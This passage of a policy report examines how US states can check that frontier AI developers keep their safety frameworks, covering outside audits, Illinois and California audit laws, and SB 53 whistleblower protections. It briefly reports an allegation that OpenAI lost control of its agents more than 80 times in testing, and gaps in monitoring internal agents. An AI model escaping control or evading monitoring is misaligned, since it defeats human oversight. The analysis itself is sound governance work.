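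Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

Future reviews may examine more directly whether companies keep their safety commitments. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company admit evaluators who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

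In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a different objection, that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a serious problem for anyone judging whether a model is safe. It matters less to an enforcer checking whether a company ran a promised test before a release, because dated records can establish this even if experts disagree about what the test proved. But Cotra's objection applies in full where a company has promised to keep risk "acceptable".

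### Scoring developers from public documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria. It adapts the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and groups them under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, it gives the supporting quotations and reasoning so that others can check the result.

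The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75 percent versus 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

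These scores measure what companies promised, not whether they kept those promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgment. Anthropic scored highest but later disclosed the 11-month gap in its filters. A company could also score low while doing more than its framework requires.

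The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' wider safety practices as well as their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains. A scorer can use public documents to check some practices, such as whether a transparency report appeared by the release date, whether it includes the results of a promised test, and whether the company named an outside evaluator.

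Someone scoring a company on what it publishes cannot see whether approval came before the test results, whether a filter was running, or whether anyone read the alerts. If a company publishes nothing about a promised test, giving it a zero may penalize it for a test it ran but didn't report, while leaving the score blank may help it hide a failure. Companies that disclose their mistakes can also look worse than companies that never searched for any. Enforcers can still use the scores to decide which companies to examine first. A company that promises outside testing but never reports any, or that has no internal auditors to catch a lapse, is a good candidate for an early request for records.

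## Using outside auditors

Checking a framework properly requires sampling logs, rerunning tests and interviewing engineers. An attorney general's office probably has too few AI specialists to do this at every large developer every year. In a compliance audit, an outside firm does much of this work, examining whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework. The developer pays, and the auditor sees internal records that a state could otherwise get only by subpoena. State lawyers can then start from a list of deviations and demand the underlying records.

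Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Illinois audit as part of a broader shift from disclosure to independent verification. The audit's scope is limited, however. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether a framework is good enough to control the risks. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass a compliance audit every year.

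### What Illinois requires

Starting 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for finishing the audit and did not define the period the audit must cover. A developer could arguably comply with the Act by hiring its first auditor in December 2028, and its first report would then appear in 2029.

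The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every critical safety incident. The auditor should still check whether the company followed its framework's process for identifying incidents.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. The report must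 disclose conflicts of interest for individual members of the audit team, but the Act does not expressly forbid such conflicts.

The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention a right to interview staff or test a safeguard directly. Accepted auditing standards may imply both rights, but a developer that wanted a narrow audit could argue that "materials" means only documents.

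In the report, the auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real authority.

"Substantially complied" is a looser test than the Act's penalty clause, which applies to any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a company promises to run a test on every new model but skips it on the twelfth. An auditor might call that substantial compliance if the twelfth model was minor, but the company has still broken its framework. A favourable report is therefore no defence to the breach, although it could help the company claim the good-faith exception for its public statements.

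Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The Act does not prohibit the developer from writing the summary itself, although a misleading summary could violate the ban on false statements about compliance.

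OpenAI, one of the companies that will have to pay for these audits, endorsed the bill and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### California's voluntary verifiers and auditor registry

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to hire anyone.

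SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also requires procedures for suspending or removing these organisations over problems such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or cybersecurity lapses, but it sets no deadline for designating the first one. An earlier version would have created a state commission on AI standards and provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

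The law gives companies a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a firm that audits a developer's adherence to its framework under SB 53 will have to register.

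Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. It leaves some of the oversight of licensed accountants to the state's accountancy board. The scheme may be expensive to run, as the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year.

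| | Illinois audit duty | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Subject | Compliance with the Act's framework section | Risks of an AI system or model | Conduct and independence of auditors |
| Deadline | Duty starts 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer qualifies if later | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registry due by 1 January 2029; registration compulsory from then |
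| State approval of auditors | None | Optional designation | Compulsory registration |
| Action against a bad auditor | None in the Act | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

Illinois's audit duty begins a year before California's registry has to open, so firms that no state has approved may carry out some of the first audits. None of these laws requires an audit before 2028, although Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Compliance audits are voluntary until 2028, unless California's November proposal for mandatory oversight leads to an earlier requirement. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to outside compliance reviews, as Homewood and colleagues noted.

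### Documents or practice

An auditor can read what a company wrote about its safeguards or examine how they work. Homewood and colleagues rank the evidence by how closely it reflects what the company does in practice. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company intends to govern itself. Internal reports and approval emails show whether the intended processes exist. The auditor has to interview staff and watch them work to find out whether they follow those processes. It needs logs, evaluation results and its own tests to check the safeguards themselves.

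The auditor also has to turn each promise into something it can check. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument that the model is safe. Homewood and colleagues break this promise into controls, specific measures that either exist or do not. In their example, the company names two people to monitor the safety case, reviews its threat model every quarter and holds a meeting about the safety case after each release. The auditor then tests a random selection of controls. The company or a firm it hires would usually draw up the list and could choose easy controls, so an auditor should compare the list with the framework before testing anything.

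*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which reflect how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documentation and practice |
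| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

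In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They counted one of METR's reviews of Anthropic among the first examples of level 1. The two highest levels were not yet feasible.

Illinois did not specify a level, but answering its question about compliance would require at least a level 2 audit. A level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and could have approved BP's trailer review at Texas City because the form was on file. A level 2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the company's tests and check whether a particular release followed the steps the company had promised. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

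Even at level 2, the auditor assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that the company is not deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' conversations are an example.

An audit can also miss a failure because of its timing. Those filters were off for 11 months, and annual audits before and after that period could both miss the lapse if each auditor examined only the safeguards running during its visit. An audit that covers the whole year's records avoids this problem, but Illinois does not expressly require one. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by events such as a planned release. These would take place when the pressure to skip a step is greatest, though companies would resist any delay.

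### Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor and pays it directly. SB 813 also lets verifiers accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates. Both laws forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is critical. Brundage and colleagues consider the ban on such fees insufficient for this reason, and note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

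The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent of them. Financial auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least 11 clients of equal size to keep each below 10 percent, and there may not be that many. A large accounting firm could easily stay under the limit because it has thousands of other clients. It would also have more to lose, because of its wider reputation, if it approved a developer that later turned out to have ignored its own framework.

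A state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Illinois already charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering its Act, so the legislature could extend the charge to cover audits. But the state would have to judge which auditors are competent, and it wants audits partly because it lacks that expertise. As a compromise, the developer could pay for an auditor that the state picks from a list of approved firms.

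Illinois does not require developers to change auditors. Rotation would make it harder for an auditor to grow too close to a client, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues' third level also depends on a lead auditor staying for several years. Because so few firms are qualified, rotating the lead auditor within a firm is probably more practical than rotating firms.

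Staff moving between auditors and developers raises a similar concern. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the signed version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods but accept that long ones could exclude too many experts. They suggest that recent employees of AI companies could work on narrow technical questions while someone more independent leads the audit.

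The Illinois auditor has no duty to tell the state about a violation. It delivers its report to the developer, which has 30 days to redact and publish it. If the developer dismissed the auditor before the audit was finished, the Act would not require either of them to explain why. US securities law is stricter. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor may have to report a serious illegal act to the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company's board neither corrects nor reports it. A similar duty in Illinois could cover deliberate concealment and serious breaches that the developer refuses to correct. Extending it to every deviation would be a mistake, because staff who see an auditor as an informer may stop talking openly. Homewood and colleagues identify such self-censorship as a significant limit on outside reviews.

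The Illinois Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report, so the auditor would face only whatever liability exists under its contract or general law. The Act does require the lead auditor to sign personally, which may help. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that such signatures improve results. Heavy liability could drive firms out of a market that has very few. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices, and setting up an oversight body that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Their model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies.

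### Standards, expertise and secrecy

Business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because there are no agreed standards for auditing AI. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" at a hearing, according to Citizen Portal, and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of inconsistent or questionable quality. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits with the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. But financial auditors measure accounts against settled accounting rules, which weakens the comparison.

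For a compliance audit, though, the framework supplies much of the missing standard. Bennett's objection, like Cotra's to talk of verification, is serious mainly for vague promises, such as taking "appropriate" measures, where an auditor would have to substitute its own judgment or accept the company's. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the auditor could report being unable to determine compliance with such a promise. An enforcer would then know which commitments the developer needs to clarify. An auditor who marks a vague promise as fulfilled adds nothing to the company's own assurance.

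Standards may also improve. SB 813 requires standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their work will help Illinois only if auditors there adopt it.

Few firms have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance experience and handling sensitive information, but low on AI expertise. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier models but had no experience of compliance reviews in 2025. The obvious answer is for the two kinds of firm to work together, with one firm responsible for the whole audit. The shortage is less severe than in most industries because only a handful of companies need an audit each year. But many of the best-qualified people hold shares in AI companies, so they are not independent.

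An auditor with full access to a developer's systems could leak sensitive information. Anyone who stole the model weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and even a description of the company's security could help an attacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure is evidence of the risk, but it covers third parties in general and doesn't measure how often auditors are responsible. Banks and cloud companies already let outsiders review their security, under controls such as supervised reading rooms and logs of every file the reviewer opens. A compliance auditor rarely needs a copy of the weights, because it can check access records and approvals instead.

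These precautions can weaken the audit. An auditor who is not allowed to take notes or keep copies will find it hard to document a finding that the company disputes. One remedy would be to let the auditor keep notes and evidence on the developer's premises, in a sealed archive that the developer cannot alter. If the state later obtained such papers, the Illinois Act would exempt them from freedom of information requests.

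### What PSM audits suggest about a clean report

OSHA's Process Safety Management rule has required chemical plants to conduct compliance audits since 1992, so it offers some evidence on whether regular audits keep companies to their written programs. At least every three years, the employer must certify that it has evaluated its compliance to verify that its procedures are adequate and that staff follow them. The audit team must include at least one person who knows the process, but nobody has to be independent of the company. The employer must document its response to each finding and confirm that it has corrected the problems. It must keep the two most recent reports but does not have to publish them or send them to OSHA.

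OSHA's refinery inspections suggest that these audits often failed to secure compliance. Inspectors found many safety recommendations that companies had left unresolved for more than five years. A refinery that audited itself on schedule would have completed at least one audit in that time, so either the auditors missed the overdue work or they reported it and the company did not finish it.

The second explanation fits Texas City better. BP's auditors had repeatedly told managers about overdue work, and the refinery kept operating.

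This evidence is limited, partly because investigators studied Texas City in detail only after it exploded. A refinery whose audit prevented an accident would probably never have become a case study. BP also used its own auditors, so its record does not establish how much an outside firm would have helped. BP might have found an independent auditor harder to ignore, particularly if it had to publish the findings.

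Illinois improves on the PSM rule by requiring independent, annual and partly public audits, but it does not expressly require developers to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The PSM rule requires companies to respond to each finding and correct deficiencies. The Illinois attorney general could partly fill this gap by asking each developer, a few months after its audit, what it did about each recommendation. The next auditor could then check the answers. Homewood and colleagues describe a stronger option, in which a company decides before the review which releases it will delay if the reviewer finds it noncompliant in key areas.

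A clean report can mislead people who do not read how the auditor reached its conclusion. An auditor might conclude that a developer "substantially complied" after three weeks of reading policies or six months of testing safeguards. Illinois requires each report to describe the auditor's method and the information reviewed, so an enforcer can tell the difference if the developer does not redact too much. If the auditor did not examine a commitment, the state should not rely on the report to exclude that commitment from its own inquiries.

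## Protecting and using insiders' reports

An employee may be in the room when a manager decides to release a model before a promised test is finished, while an auditor may visit once a year. If the release harms nobody outside the company, that employee and a few colleagues may be the only people who know the company broke its framework.

Subpoenas do not reliably solve this problem. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. An insider could tell investigators what staff called those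 incidents and where they recorded them, so that investigators could request the files by name in their next demand.

Insiders have good reasons to stay quiet. A 2010 study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales covered 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. In 82 percent of cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was publicly named, that employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or losing responsibilities. AI staff may also have much of their wealth in their employer's shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements required departing staff never to criticise the company, at the risk of losing equity they had already earned.

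### What SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code. They apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework. A developer may not use a policy or contract to prevent a "covered employee" from making a protected report, or punish one who does. The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

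It is unclear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses a narrow reading that covers only safety staff who work on catastrophic risk. A broad reading would add everyone in information security, because the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss. (For the incident reports that companies must file, such a theft counts only if someone is hurt.) The Institute thinks the protections probably cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

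A covered employee is protected if she reports that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, incidents or honest statements. She is also protected if she reports that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, whether or not they break any law. For either report, she needs only "reasonable cause to believe" it is true, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

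Reports of danger are harder to make safely, because the danger must reach SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either. Few engineers could estimate such numbers with confidence, and the Institute worries that the threshold will discourage them from trying.

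SB 53 also protects a report only if the employee makes it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators, or the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their incident reports to that office. The law does not define "federal authority", and the term might not include members of Congress.

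Large frontier developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to make reports anonymously. Every month, the developer must update the person who made a report on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director accused in the report. This rule addresses a failure seen at BP, where reports to the board left out three major accidents at Texas City.

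The channel still has weaknesses. SB 53 does not say what makes a process "reasonable", so a company could have the channel run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. It also does not forbid the company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem. An employee may use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

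An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the developer, whereas only the Attorney General can sue over the framework, as the National Law Review notes. She must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in what the developer did to her. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief early in the case, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend that relief. If she wins, the court can make the developer pay her attorney's fees.

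These remedies matter more than the state's penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation under the general Labor Code. That is too little to deter a company large enough to need a framework.

### A promised evaluation that nobody ran

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before release, whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons. An engineer who runs these tests returns from leave and finds that the company released a model the previous week and that the test log has no run for that model.

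She is almost certainly a covered employee, because her job is to assess a catastrophic risk. She does not have to show that the model is dangerous, because skipping the test breaches the framework and therefore violates SB 53. The empty log gives her reasonable cause to believe the test was skipped. If a colleague had run it on another system without telling her, she would be wrong but still protected.

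She could tell her manager, use the anonymous channel or go straight to the Attorney General. SB 53 would probably protect her even if her manager already knew about the test. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that the state's general whistleblower law protects a report even when the recipient already has the information, and a court would have little reason to read SB 53 differently. But SB 53 would not protect her if she told only a reporter or a friend at another laboratory.

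If the company fired her three weeks after she reported, citing poor performance, the timing would help her show that the report contributed to the decision. If her last review was good, the company would find it hard to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A warning about her work issued before the report would help the company considerably.

Her position would be weaker if the company had promised only to test models "where appropriate". She might still reasonably believe that skipping the test was a violation, but the company would argue that it had used its discretion. She could report the danger instead, but would need reason to believe that the untested model posed a risk on the scale of 50 casualties. Vague commitments therefore make it riskier for employees to speak up and harder for the state to win a case.

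SB 53's own protection probably does not cover an engineer in the billing department who notices that nobody charged any computing time to the evaluation. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does cover him. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency (including the Office of Emergency Services), a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not protect him if he reports a danger that breaks no law. The company also does not have to give him access to its anonymous channel, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks he would be protected if he used it to report a violation.

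A self-employed contractor hired to run the same tests would have neither protection. If she worked full-time for the developer on a long contract, she could argue that she was legally an employee, but she would have to win that argument before a court considered the retaliation. An employee of an outside evaluation firm probably has some protection against his own employer under section 1102.5, but the developer could respond to his report by ending the firm's contract.

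| Person who reports | Protection for reporting the skipped test | Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law | Guaranteed access to the anonymous channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who runs safety evaluations | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Yes |
| Engineer in the billing department | Section 1102.5 | None in these laws | No |
| Self-employed evaluator | None in these laws | None in these laws | No |

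### What the late amendments removed

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. In July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill protected every employee of a large developer from retaliation. It would also have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess or manage catastrophic risk, and those firms' staff. Contractors had lost their protection by the 11 September hearing, when the committee listed the changes made to answer opponents' concerns. The final version also limits the bill's own protections to covered employees, and requires a "specific and substantial danger" where the July version required only a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 casualties to 50, which helped whistleblowers.

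Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* welcomed the secure channel and the duty to inform employees of their rights, but warned that limits on who can report and what they can report may deter people with reasonable concerns.

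The California Legislature, however, expressly preserved section 1102.5, including the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of SB 53. Since breaking the framework is a violation, every employee who sees a broken commitment can report it. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the general law gives these employees similar help with the burden of proof and temporary relief, so "illusion" is too strong a word for most of the reports an enforcer needs.

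It does fit contractors, whom the general law does not cover either. Developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so some of the people best placed to notice a skipped test have the least protection. The legislature could fix this by restoring the July clause on outside firms and adding a ban on retaliation, without reopening the rest of the law.

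### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face hack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over his communications with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's dismissal concerned an executive's email account, which she said she could still open because IT had not removed her access.

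OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The researchers dispute this. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors cite the dismissals as evidence that a company left to police itself shares only what it wants to share. Koch and the co-authors help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

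SB 53 may not help the researchers much. METR is neither a government authority nor a supervisor, so speaking to its staff is not a protected disclosure under SB 53 or section 1102.5, even if OpenAI had assigned the employee to work with them. To use either law, each researcher would have to identify a separate report, such as telling a manager that OpenAI was not following its framework. Recommending better safety policies would probably not be enough. If one of them made such a report, the lack of written reasons for the dismissal could hurt OpenAI, which would have to justify it by clear and convincing evidence.

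This is a serious gap, because developers' frameworks rely on outside evaluators and those evaluators rely on candid staff. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. A simple remedy would be to protect reports to any evaluator the developer has engaged, provided they concern the subject of the evaluation. The company could still discipline someone for passing on unrelated secrets.

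Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Employees who disagree with those decisions have turned to the press. On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who warned that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. SB 53 does not expressly protect employees who go to the press, even when they see an imminent danger.

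### Protection elsewhere

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois whistleblower obligations take effect on 1 January 2027. For the first year, there will therefore be no breaches of the state's framework duty for staff to report. According to Morrison Foerster, the Act creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise AI safety concerns. Since 2025, the state's general whistleblower law has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

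New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, already covers some people whom California leaves out. It protects former employees and many independent contractors as well as current employees. They can report a suspected violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a supervisor or a public body. A danger to one person can be enough. But workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. New York's law would be much better than California's for the contractor in the example above.

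The European Union's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025 for people who work with providers of general-purpose models. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and the Office can send follow-up questions without learning who they are. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report such breaches. It covers contractors, suppliers' staff and even relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public. But the directive works through the laws of member states, so an engineer employed in San Francisco could use the channel and still have little protection against being fired.

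In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress. The bill would protect contractors and current and former employees who report violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or security failures that might allow someone to steal AI technology. It would protect reports to Congress, which SB 53 may not. But breaking a framework published under state law would not in itself violate federal law, so an employee would often have to show a danger as well. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

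### Filing deadlines and rewards

The workplace safety law that applies to refineries shows how a short deadline can undermine legal protection. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns. But a worker has only 30 days after the retaliation to complain to OSHA, and someone who has just lost a job may need most of that time to find a lawyer and work out why they lost it. Only the Labor Department can sue the employer under that section.

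The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that about a fifth of complaints to OSHA under this and other whistleblower laws had ended in the worker's favour, nearly always through a settlement. Some of the other complaints were presumably weak, so the figure does not measure how often real victims lost, but it suggests that workers should not have to depend entirely on an agency to pursue their cases. California avoids both problems by giving workers a year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner about retaliation and letting them also sue.

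Rewards give employees something to gain by reporting, while protection only limits what they lose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The program also attracts many tips of little value. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

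The awards show that the SEC obtained useful information, but not how much of it the agency would have received without offering rewards. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where federal law often rewards people who reveal fraud against the government, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the large gap is some evidence that rewards encourage reporting.

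Copying the SEC's formula into SB 53 would achieve little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation would not exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without a threshold, the largest reward for one violation would be $300,000, which may be much less than the shares and salary a senior researcher would put at risk. A reward would have to come from a separate fund or be based on something other than the penalty. An AI employee can already seek an SEC award if a developer misled investors about safety, but not for reporting only that the developer broke its framework.

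### Turning a tip into evidence

An enforcer can use a tip to decide where to look, but a tip seldom proves a violation. In the first conversation, the investigator should establish which commitment the company broke, for which version of the model and on what date, and whether the employee saw the events herself or heard about them. If a colleague told her that a test never took place, the state needs that colleague's testimony or the test log.

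The state should act quickly on an employee's tip, because the employee may lose access to the company's systems and the company may delete records under its normal schedule. The state can order the company to preserve records, then confirm the tip with other evidence, such as logs of computing jobs. Both steps can expose the employee. If only one team knew about a skipped biological test, a subpoena for that test alone would suggest that the tip came from that team. A demand for every evaluation from the last three releases would take longer to review but reveal much less about the source.

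The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not guaranteeing confidentiality to people who report to the state. An older law provides some confidentiality for covered employees who use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The hotline rule does not guarantee confidentiality after that stage. If the case goes to court and depends on the employee's testimony, the company will almost certainly learn her name. An investigator should explain this to her at the start, and should try to build a case from records so that it does not depend on her testimony.

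The employee should not search for documents outside her normal work. Wang's dismissal shows how easily a company can cite access to someone else's files as its reason for firing a person, whatever actually happened in that case. Federal trade secret law protects anyone, including a contractor, who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. But that immunity does not cover every way of obtaining a document, and messages with the company's lawyers may be privileged. The state should have a separate team screen any documents she provides, so that privileged material does not taint the investigation.

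A state that receives good tips also needs people who can understand them and the power to act on them. If an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene. He may pass the report to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. SB 53 does not require him to tell the employee what he did with it, although it requires companies to give monthly updates to people who report through their internal channels. An employee who hears nothing from the state may reasonably conclude that journalists are more likely to listen.

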